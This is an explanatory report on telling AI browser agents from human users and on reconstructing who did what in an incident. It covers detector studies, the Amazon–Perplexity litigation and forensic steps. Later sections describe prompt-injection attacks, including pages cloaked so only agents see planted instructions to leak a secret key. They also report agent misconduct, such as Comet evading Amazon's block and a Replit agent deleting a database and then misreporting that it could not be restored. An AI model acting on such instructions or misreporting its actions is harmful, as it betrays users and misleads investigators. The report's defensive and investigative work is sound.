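The classifiers can also choose only from a fixed list of labels, so they have to label a new agent as either a known agent or a person. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) trained four detectors to distinguish people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through the scripting tool Playwright. Three of the four labelled between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label and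 trained on examples of it, detection became perfect.

Pauses while the model decided what to do were expected to reveal agents, but the classifier did just as well without the features that measured them. The useful signal came from Playwright, which doesn't produce the continuous pointer and scroll-wheel events of a physical mouse. The result may therefore not apply to agents that control the browser or the desktop in another way.

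Their human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs (anti-bot puzzles). This was a possible flaw because solving a puzzle involves different movements from filling in a form. Detection remained perfect after the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, which makes the flaw less worrying. However, the classifier might still have picked up differences between the two recording systems.

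*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a site that already knows a visitor is an agent can tell which model is behind it. The researchers ran 14 models through the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon. Their classifier's F1 was 96% for the best-identified model and 45% in the weakest result, compared with about 7% for guessing. When they tested the classifier on a different harness, its performance fell almost to chance. The patterns it had learned were specific to the combination of model and harness, so an update to either could make a classifier out of date.

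They also tested whether the classifier could recognise when a model was missing from its list. It usually did better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had examples of it, but when the model was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unknown in three of four tests.

Wang and colleagues expect that agents may resemble people more closely as they improve. The browser fingerprint of ChatGPT's agent changed during their study. An accuracy figure from early 2026 therefore shows what was possible with the agents of that time, and a site would have to keep testing its detector against new agents.

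### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if agents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 10,000 sessions, 2% of which involve an agent. Its detector catches 99% of agents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of people (its false alarm rate).

- Of the 200 agent sessions, the detector flags 198.
- Of the 9,800 human sessions, it flags 98.
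- It therefore raises 296 alarms, and 198 of them are right.

```
198 / (198 + 98) = 0.67
```

About one alarm in three concerns a person, although the detector is right about 99% of sessions overall. The result depends heavily on how common agents are and on the false alarm rate:

| Sessions with an agent | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 3% | 40% |
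| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |

The perfect scores in the studies don't establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent human sessions, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues had 30 human sessions, so the rate could be as high as about 10%. In the FP-Agent study, a fifth of the human runs is about 109, which gives an upper limit of nearly 3%. The real uncertainty is greater, because runs by the same student are not independent and neither group represents the public.

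An alarm that is right two times in three may be good enough for a shop deciding when to ask for another login check, because a wrongly flagged person can pass the check and carry on. The same alarm is a much weaker basis for deciding what one employee did.

### Errors that affect the same people repeatedly

Some people use a computer in ways that resemble the agents in these studies. The most important behavioural feature in the FP-Agent classifier was whether the visitor had pasted text. The range of curvature in the pointer's path came next, followed by how long keys stayed down. Assistive technology can change all three:

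- Dictation software may insert a whole sentence at once, with no key presses.
- Someone who uses a screen reader often moves between buttons with the keyboard, so the pointer may not move at all.
- A switch device or eye tracker can select a button without the hand movements that a mouse would record.
- An on-screen keyboard may produce very regular key timings.

Password managers and touchscreens can have similar effects. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues report results for users of assistive technology, so the error rate for these users is unknown and could be far higher than the overall average.

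These errors also don't cancel out over time. If Keller dictates because of a wrist injury, a detector may flag her every day for the same reason. Twenty alarms would then be hardly better evidence than one, and an employer who treated them as twenty independent findings could penalise her for a disability.

### One employee and one click

A detector can also err in the other direction, by labelling an agent as a person. That is the more dangerous mistake for Keller, since her employer already suspects her of taking the customer list. Suppose that she and the agent were equally likely to have made the export, and that the detector labels 99% of people and 35% of agents as human. A "human" result would be right only about 74% of the time:

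```
0.99 / (0.99 + 0.35) = 0.74
```

The 35% is close to the figure Choudhary and colleagues found for detectors trained without examples of agents. A detector trained on Keller's agent should do much better, but her employer would need to know that the detector had been trained on that agent.

The studies also classified whole visits, while Keller's employer wants to know about one action. Exporting a report might take two clicks and no typing, so the detector would lack some of its best evidence. A recording of the pointer's movements would still help. If the pointer jumped to the Export button with no movement beforehand, that would suggest an agent, unless Keller was using a touchscreen or the keyboard.

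A label for the whole session could be wrong about part of it. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that behaviour on sites using Precursor often shifts from human to agent and back within one session. Labelling Keller's whole session "agent" or "human" would misattribute either her edit or the agent's merges, and wouldn't show who made the export.

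### Signals that someone must store in time

Nobody can reconstruct pointer movements from an ordinary audit log. The browser passes each pointer event to the page and then discards it, unless a script sends it somewhere. The TLS message is also lost after the connection opens unless the site records it. If the customer database kept only the IP address and User-Agent string, an expert could not run any of these behavioural tests later.

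A site that uses a detection service may not have the evidence either. Elmore and Wolters write that Cloudflare does not show Precursor's behavioural signals to customers or tie them to user accounts. According to *Precursor*, Cloudflare's guide for site owners, customers instead see the distribution of bot scores and how often security rules matched. Cloudflare also offers views of individual sessions, but the site would still have to connect a session to r.keller and to the export.

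The application could save the detector's result with each sensitive action. It should also save the time span the result covers and the detector's version. Lee and Elmore distinguish requests that Cloudflare considers definitely automated, because they match a known pattern, from those that its statistical model rates as likely automated. Recording both as "bot" would lose that difference. Cloudflare is also preparing a model that continually adjusts itself, so the same session might get a different score later.

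Storing the underlying measurements would let an outside expert check the result, but these measurements are sensitive. Keyboard timing and pointer movement can help identify a person as well as an agent. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 users in which people's browsing habits reduced their anonymity by 78% to 85% within their first minute of browsing. An employer that kept every movement could build a detailed record of how its staff work, including signs of an injury or disability.

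To reduce that risk, the application could store whether pointer movement or a key press preceded the click for exports and payments, and for how long, then delete the rest. This wouldn't prove who clicked Export, but it would keep the most relevant behavioural detail.

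## Websites, agent makers and the duty to identify

If agents had to identify themselves, websites would have much less need to study pointer movements. Amazon's terms of use require agents to do so. When Perplexity's Comet browser began shopping in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying its agent, Amazon demanded that Perplexity comply and then sued. The appeal depended on a different question, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

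### Amazon's demand

In its *Conditions of Use* (2025), Amazon defines an agent as software or a service that acts for someone autonomously or semi-autonomously. An agent must add its name to the User-Agent string of every request, in this form:

```
Agent/[agent name]
```

Amazon also forbids agents to imitate the speed or pattern of human typing and navigation, or to solve CAPTCHAs. If a site asks whether a visitor is a person or a computer, the agent must answer truthfully. Amazon can limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion", even if the agent identifies itself.

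The two companies had clashed before Comet existed. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gives Amazon's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity offered a feature called "Buy with Pro" that placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning their purchases, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet avoids that problem by using the customer's own account, but Amazon's records then name only the customer.

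Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's allegation that Srinivas did not deny the agent was shopping unidentified.

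Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. Chrome's user-agent string alone is weak evidence of a disguise, since agents in Chromium browsers often send it anyway. A change made to get around Amazon's block would be much stronger evidence, but the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly made one.

On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter giving it three days to comply, then sued on 4 November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of passing off automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity had answered the letter before the suit in a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation". *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent working for a user has the "same permissions" as the user. Amazon replied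 that other companies' agents identify themselves.

Perplexity argues that its agent has the same permissions as the user, which explains why Amazon's servers accept the agent's requests. But the user and the agent are still different parties, and Amazon wanted to know which of them was shopping.

### The computer-access claims

Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win on the CFAA claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

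1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or went beyond what it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. obtained it from a protected computer, a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. At this stage, a judge estimates whether the claim is likely to succeed and weighs the harm to each side, but doesn't reach a final verdict.

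Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California indicated that the decision was close, then granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The law firm Cooley, in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), took this to mean that an agent's access may be unlawful even with the user's consent. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal.

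On 4 August, a panel of three judges vacated it. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained why Amazon was unlikely to prove even the first element, access. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Smith took the clearest description of this from a brief by the EFF (2026), a digital rights group, Mozilla and others.
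2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The agent is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
3. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one.
4. The question is therefore whether Perplexity uses the agent to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence so far, it doesn't. The user enters them, with the agent's help.

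Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be held responsible for the agent's choices because Perplexity's servers direct the agent. It relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the Ninth Circuit had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it was allowed to.

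Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details. It also cited a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied data that users had received from Facebook. Smith didn't fully accept this comparison either, because BrandTotal's extension collected data passively and Comet's agent appears to do more.

He found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity were illegally entering Amazon's computers, prosecutors might charge Comet's users with helping it.

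The California claim failed for the same reason. The state's law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but the court still had to ask which person caused the processing.

This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling is narrow. The panel didn't decide whether Comet had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the necessary losses, or whether Comet has to identify its agent. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and whether different evidence about Perplexity's control over the agent would change the result. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

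Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against harm from agents and should be able to set the terms for agents' access. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the panel believed, it may be able to raise the access question again.

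### Access, choice and responsibility

The Ninth Circuit decided only who enters a computer system for the purposes of two laws against intrusion, so "the user accesses the site" does not mean that the user performed every action there.

Under this reasoning, the user would still have been the one accessing the fake Walmart store when Comet ordered the Apple Watch there without asking for approval. The legal answer about access is the same whether the user approved the purchase or never saw it, so it can't help establish which happened.

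Some of the panel's reasons also have nothing to do with who clicked. Lenity, for example, is a good reason for a court to read "access" narrowly because it protects people from prosecution under an unclear law.

Responsibility for the result is a separate matter. Amazon's 2025 terms require customers to accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts. Amazon could cite that clause against a customer who wanted to undo an agent's order, even if everyone agreed that the agent had chosen the product. The customer might have a claim against the agent's maker, since the panel didn't rule out tort claims.

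These disputes may produce few public decisions. On 14 August 2026, Amazon began requiring most customer disputes to go to individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) points out that one customer's result sets no precedent for another customer's case. Customers can still use small claims courts.

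An audit log can therefore list both the user and the agent without contradicting the Ninth Circuit. If Keller's agent made the 14:07 export, the customer database could record that her account authorised it and that an agent carried it out. Her employer would be wrong to cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* to support the claim that Keller exported the records.

### Amazon's block on Muse

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its store. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

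According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, scrapes account data, and shows people products without regard to their shopping history.

Meta did not respond to several news outlets' questions about the block. It had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Amazon and Meta could both be right about passwords, because Meta may store a password that the model can't see. Meta's statement doesn't address the charge that Muse conceals its identity.

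Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse, perhaps from the network address of Meta's cloud. Comet is harder to recognise because it runs on the user's own computer.

The cloud browser also makes Muse a different legal case from Comet. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, but a computer in Meta's cloud does contact them. A court might therefore find that Meta accesses the store, or it might still treat Muse as the user's tool because the user gives it the task. Amazon's notice, however, cited its terms rather than hacking law.

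Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, so Amazon could easily recognise it.

### Why robots.txt doesn't help

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. A rule names the visitor and then lists what it may not open:

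```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

Site operators use this rule to ask ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions, to stay away from the whole site. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules for ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler by November 2025.

To follow such a rule, a program has to read the file and look for its name. If Muse doesn't give a name when it browses, as Amazon says, Amazon has no name to put in the file. Amazon could write a rule for `*`, which covers every crawler without a rule of its own, but that would also turn away search engines it hadn't listed. Ordinary browsers don't read robots.txt, so an agent that works through one ignores the file unless its maker programmed it to check.

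A site also can't force anyone to follow its rules. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes Amazon's rules as not legally binding.

Amazon's own Amzn-User program fetches web pages to answer customers' questions. In its guide for website owners, Amazon explains that the program "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user can initiate its actions. Perplexity makes a similar argument for Comet. But Amzn-User is named in its User-Agent string, and Amazon publishes its network addresses, so sites can block it.

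Other large shops were less restrictive. Walmart and eBay had not blocked AI bots in their robots.txt files when Modern Retail checked them in 2025, as PPC Land reported in *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*. Those files contain only the shops' requests to crawlers, so they don't show whether either shop would let an agent check out in a customer's account.

### The case for compulsory identification

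The most direct benefit would be better records. A shop could save the agent's name with each order as it came in, so an expert wouldn't have to examine laptops afterwards to identify the agent. A customer who disputed an order would know which company to ask for a transcript.

Identification would also help a site respond to security problems. Suppose researchers discover that an agent follows instructions hidden in product reviews. A shop that had stored agents' names could find every order that agent placed in the past month, warn those customers and require confirmation for the agent's new purchases. Without names, the shop would have to require confirmation from everyone or guess which sessions to check.

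A customer who suddenly starts buying faster than a person could may have lost control of the account or may have started using an agent. A shop that can recognise legitimate agents can apply stricter fraud checks to the remaining fast sessions.

The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence that Comet was dangerous. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since addressed them. The evidence was too weak to support an urgent order against one product, but a general duty to identify could still be worthwhile, because a shop can benefit from knowing that an agent was on its site without having to show that the agent is dangerous.

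Amazon's own rule would achieve only part of this, because a User-Agent string is easy to fake. A shop that wanted reliable records would have to ask for a signature, such as those in Web Bot Auth. Even then, the duty would mainly affect companies willing to obey it. Criminals would continue to pass their agents off as human users, and shops would still have to look for them.

### The case against it

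Websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, which is probably why Cloudflare's free controls stopped Manus. The Ninth Circuit noted that a User-Agent string that identified Comet would let Amazon block it. Under Amazon's current terms, an agent maker that complies may lose access sooner than one that doesn't.

Shops may have commercial reasons to exclude agents. Amazon has its own AI shopping products, and it earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. An agent that goes straight to a product may never display the sponsored listings. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competing AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). That explanation serves Perplexity's interests, but Amazon does have a commercial incentive to exclude rival agents, and its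 terms would allow it to block them for that reason alone.

Perplexity also argues that users have "the right to choose their own AI" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). People already use software that fills in forms, compares prices or reads pages aloud, usually without having to tell the shop. If the law treats an agent as the user's tool, a shop needs a good reason to demand more information about this tool than about others.

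Some people would give up more privacy than others. Amazon's definition of an agent seems broad enough to include an assistive program that moves through a page on spoken instructions. A customer who can't use a mouse might then have to reveal a disability with every request. Websites could also track people whose agents send unique identifiers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity's side of the appeal. The institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that both groups asked the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. Someone could agree with them about those laws and still want agents to identify themselves.

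Much of the disagreement is about what a website may do once it knows that a visitor is an agent. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. These are separate demands, and the first has much stronger support. A lawmaker could require agents to give their product name at login, payment and other sensitive steps, while forbidding sites to turn an agent away because a competitor made it. Sites could still ask for an extra confirmation or block an agent with a known security flaw.

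Such a compromise would be hard to police, because a shop could describe a commercial decision as a security measure. But it would give investigators most of what they need.

### Disclosure laws and contracts

The duty that Amazon accuses Perplexity and Meta of ignoring comes from Amazon's own terms. The two hacking laws in the Perplexity case prohibit unauthorised access, but they don't require software to identify itself.

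Some laws require automated systems to disclose themselves, but they address other situations. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to influence a sale or a vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated, which poorly fits an account that a customer and an agent share. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. That could matter if an agent chatted with a shop's employee, but an agent's clicks go to a web server rather than a person. Other duties may apply in particular countries or industries, such as banking.

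The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service, but contracts normally bind only those who agree to them. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, and Amazon applies its agent rules to anyone who uses an agent or enables its use. To win against an agent's maker, Amazon would probably have to show that the maker had also accepted the terms or had wrongfully caused customers to break them. Suing the customers would be legally simpler but unattractive for a shop.

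### Business software

Amazon applies similar rules to companies that sell through its store. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes an agent policy that took effect on 4 March 2026. It covers sellers' tools, such as programs that adjust prices or run advertising campaigns. These tools must identify themselves at all times, follow the policy and stop if Amazon asks. A seller could therefore lose a tool it depends on at Amazon's request, even if the tool has never concealed anything.

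Vendors of workplace software, such as the customer database Keller uses, typically earn their money from subscriptions, so they lose no advertising revenue when an agent skips a page. They may still dislike outside agents if those agents let a company buy fewer licences, or if they sell their own agent. Their customers are employers, who often want to know about agent use as much as the vendors do.

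An employer should check its contract with each vendor before approving a browser agent, because the terms may restrict automated access even when the employee has permission to see every record. If Keller's agent broke such a rule, the vendor might have a complaint against her employer regardless of who made the 14:07 export. To improve its own records, the employer could also ask for contract terms under which the vendor admits approved agents that identify themselves and saves their names in the audit log.

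## Reconstructing an incident

If the vendor doesn't record agents' names, Keller's employer has to work out who made the 14:07 export from whatever evidence already exists. Suppose that a security analyst notices the export at 16:00 the same day. Keller says that she had asked an agent to merge duplicates and knows nothing about an export. The analyst has five explanations to test:

1. Keller exported the records herself.
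2. She told the agent to export them.
3. The agent misread its task and exported them as a step towards merging duplicates.
4. Text on a page told the agent to export them.
5. Someone else used her session, perhaps with a stolen cookie.

### Saving the evidence

AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a guide to responding when an agent has caused harm, ranks evidence by how soon it disappears. The agent's live session comes first, followed by the computer's memory, the agent's local files, its provider's logs and the logs of the services it used. The maintainer calls this early version "not yet battle-tested", but forensic examiners have long worked in this kind of order. Applied to Keller's case, the advice comes to roughly this:

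1. Keep the browser and the agent's panel open, and photograph or export the conversation. Closing the agent may destroy text that exists only in memory.
2. If data might still be leaving the company, note the session's identifier and end the session from the customer database's side. The agent loses its access, but its conversation stays on the laptop.
3. Copy the laptop's memory if the company has the tools, then its drive.
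4. Ask the agent's maker to preserve its records of Keller's account for that afternoon.
5. Export the logs of the customer database, the firewall and the login system.
6. Write down the exact versions of the browser, the agent and the model, since a provider can change a model without notice.
7. Have Keller write down what she remembers before she sees any of the logs.

Investigators can easily forget to request records from the agent's maker. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* points out that the evidence may be split between the user's device and an outside company, which deletes its share on its own schedule.

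The guide also warns against asking the agent why it acted, at least at first. The exchange would add to the conversation the analyst is trying to preserve, and a fluent answer could change what Keller thinks she remembers.

### Matching the records in time

After converting every record to Coordinated Universal Time, the analyst still has to allow for clocks that disagree by a few seconds. Events that appear in two records can show the difference. If the analyst has the agent transcript, the agent's merges serve this purpose, because the database logged them too. Shown here in local time, the entries might compare like this:

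| Action | Agent transcript | Database log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First merge | 14:03:21 | 14:03:24 | 3 seconds |
| Second merge | 14:04:40 | 14:04:42 | 2 seconds |
| Third merge | 14:06:02 | 14:06:05 | 3 seconds |
| Export | 14:07:10 | 14:07:12 | 2 seconds |

The database entries come two or three seconds after the matching transcript entries, and the export fits that pattern, though the times in real transcripts can be less exact.

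A match in time is weak evidence when a person and an agent share a browser, because the agent is nearly always doing something. Suppose that it takes a step every ten seconds, and that the analyst counts any step within three seconds of the export as a match. If Keller had clicked Export at a random moment, her click would still have matched one of the agent's steps 60% of the time:

```
(3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6
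```

A match with a step that clicks Export is much stronger evidence, because the agent rarely takes such a step. The evidence is stronger still if both records mention 4,000 rows. Even so, the agent might have opened an export dialog and Keller might then have clicked the final button.

### Testing the five explanations

A record helps the analyst only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. In an ordinary log, the actor field would contain r.keller under all five explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

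| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keller exported the records | A screen recording of her doing so; natural pointer movement to the Export button; a complete transcript without an export step | An export step in the transcript; a locked screen at 14:07 |
| She told the agent to | A prompt that asks for the export, or her approval of it | All her prompts and approvals, with no such request among them |
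| The agent misread its task | An export step after the merge request, with nothing in the pages it read to prompt one | A prompt or a page that asks for an export |
| A page injected the instruction | Saved page text that asks for an export, which the agent read before the export step | Everything the agent read, with no such text in it |
| Someone stole the session | The same session on an unfamiliar device; software on the laptop that copies cookies | A download at 14:07 in Keller's own browser, with a matching export step |

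More than one explanation can be partly true. If Keller had asked the agent to "back up and merge" the records, people could reasonably disagree about whether she had asked for an export. AI Investigations' guide advises keeping several hypotheses open and writing down what evidence would distinguish them. It also includes a hypothesis not listed above, that the agent was pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A single export doesn't suggest this, but several steps towards getting the list out of the company, with attempts to hide them, would.

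A prompt under Keller's name may not be hers either. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* describes malicious software that copied active browser sessions and used them to log in to people's Claude accounts without a password or second authentication factor. Some agents accept tasks from a phone and carry them out on a laptop, so an intruder in Keller's agent account might be able to instruct her agent. The analyst should check which device and IP address the prompt came from.

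An approval can also mislead. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that asking a person to confirm an action offers no protection if the person can't trust what the request displays. A malicious page might influence the agent's description of the action, so that Keller approves "save a backup" and the agent exports the whole customer list. The paper proposes showing the evidence in a part of the browser that the page can't alter. For payments, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information shown to each participant, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). An analyst would need a similar record for the export, because a log entry that reads only "approved" doesn't show what Keller thought she was approving.

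### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the user's request and the content of web pages as text in the same context, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. An attacker can put instructions in a product review, a comment, an advertisement, an invisible part of the page or a label meant for screen readers. *The Verifiable Action Card* uses an older term from computer security, "confused deputy", for a program that others can trick into misusing its authority.

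In an audit of an AI browser, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract a user's email data, according to *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026). Such an attack typically begins with a harmless request, such as summarising a page. The page contains the attacker's instructions, which the agent follows by opening the user's logged-in email and passing on what it finds. The email service's log would show only the user's own session reading the user's own messages.

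That was a test, and investigators of real products often lack the records to explain an injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify the email and inadequate filtering as causes, but could not determine why the model followed the hidden instructions. It might have misclassified them as a user request, or classified them correctly as external text and followed them anyway. To tell which happened, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's outputs and reasoning, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

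### Pages shown only to agents

The analyst may open every page that the agent visited and find nothing suspicious. That doesn't rule out an injection, because a website can show agents a different page. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes how:

1. The site examines each visitor's address, browser properties and behaviour for signs of an agent.
2. It sends people, and any visitor it can't classify, the ordinary page.
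3. It sends an agent a version with added instructions, which may look the same or be a different page altogether.
4. The added text can also tell the agent to finish its original task, so that the user sees the expected result.

Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website of programming documentation. The site showed the documentation to people, but agents got a page with instructions to prove their identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models he tried, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, he ran them in Cursor, a programming tool that can read such keys, and he doesn't report how many times he repeated the test. The results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would work against a consumer browser agent.

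A local agent would be harder for the site to recognise, but the site could still look for traces of the agent's extension or for the typing and pointer movements that Wang and colleagues measured.

The analyst needs the text that the agent received at the time, which may survive in the transcript or the browser's cache. Sending the same agent back to the page isn't a reliable check, because the site may show the added text only once, or its owner may have removed it.

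Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors, but this would also make them harder for honest sites to recognise. If an agent signs its requests, however, a malicious site can use the signature to identify it immediately.

Keller's customer database is an unlikely source of this kind of attack on its customers. But someone may have edited a customer record since 14:07, so the analyst should check the database's change history as well as the current text.

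### What the transcript and the model's explanation leave out

An agent transcript can miss more than Keller's own clicks:

- A script on the page may send a request that no click triggered.
- The harness may report a successful click although the page moved and the click landed on another button.
- An earlier choice may still have an effect. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a data collection policy that the user or the agent accepted in a previous session, which later snapshots of the browser may not show.

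The cause may also lie outside the conversation. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw loads notes from earlier sessions and replaces parts of long conversations with summaries. An instruction the agent picked up from a page last week could therefore affect it today, even if today's pages are harmless. They also point out that the transcript can contain more than the user saw, because with some models OpenClaw shows the user the final answer but not the tool calls. An export recorded in the transcript therefore isn't evidence that the user knew about it.

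If the analyst later asks the agent why it exported the records, the model will generate a new answer from the conversation rather than recall its reasons, though the answer may still be right. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in 2025 and then falsely claimed that nobody could restore it. In another case, an agent that had deleted a law professor's files told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That explanation doesn't identify the instruction, page or software fault that led to the deletion.

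Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced it. But the earlier reasoning can be incomplete, so the analyst should treat it as a lead to test.

### The application log alone

All five explanations are consistent with the database's ordinary log. The log shows the office's IP address, which makes a thief elsewhere less likely, but malicious software on Keller's laptop would use the same address. An agent could have made three merges in three minutes, but so could a skilled employee.

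The employer can conclude only that someone or something exported the list through Keller's session. It has good reason to investigate further but no basis for accusing her of taking the list.

### The log and the laptop

Suppose the browser on Keller's laptop downloaded a customer file at 14:07, the agent was active from 14:02 to 14:15, and a scan finds no malicious software. Because the file was downloaded on the laptop, it is very unlikely that a thief used a copied cookie on another computer. Malicious software could still have controlled the browser and escaped the scan, but the analyst can reasonably rank that explanation last.

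Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* argues for device records partly because agent makers report on their own products. That is a good reason to collect both device records and the makers' reports.

Other device records might show whether Keller or the agent exported the file. If the laptop had logged that Keller locked her screen at 14:06, she could hardly have clicked Export a minute later, but an agent in a browser extension might have kept working. A full transcript on the laptop would help even more, but in this version of the case the laptop has neither record.

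The analyst can conclude that the export took place in the browser on Keller's laptop while her agent was active, but not whether she or the agent clicked. The analyst may still be able to tell from the laptop where the file went, which is more pressing for the employer. If there is no sign that anyone opened, copied or uploaded it, the company has less reason to fear that the list reached a competitor.

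### The log, the laptop, the transcript and an actor claim

The last set of records exists only if the company and its vendor prepared for it. Suppose that Keller's agent had a marked session of its own, that the database saved an actor claim with each action, and that the company can retrieve the complete transcript. The analyst can then combine the records:

| Time | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
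| 14:02:08 | Transcript | Keller asks the agent to merge duplicate customer records |
| 14:05:31 | Database log | r.keller changes a phone number in her own session |
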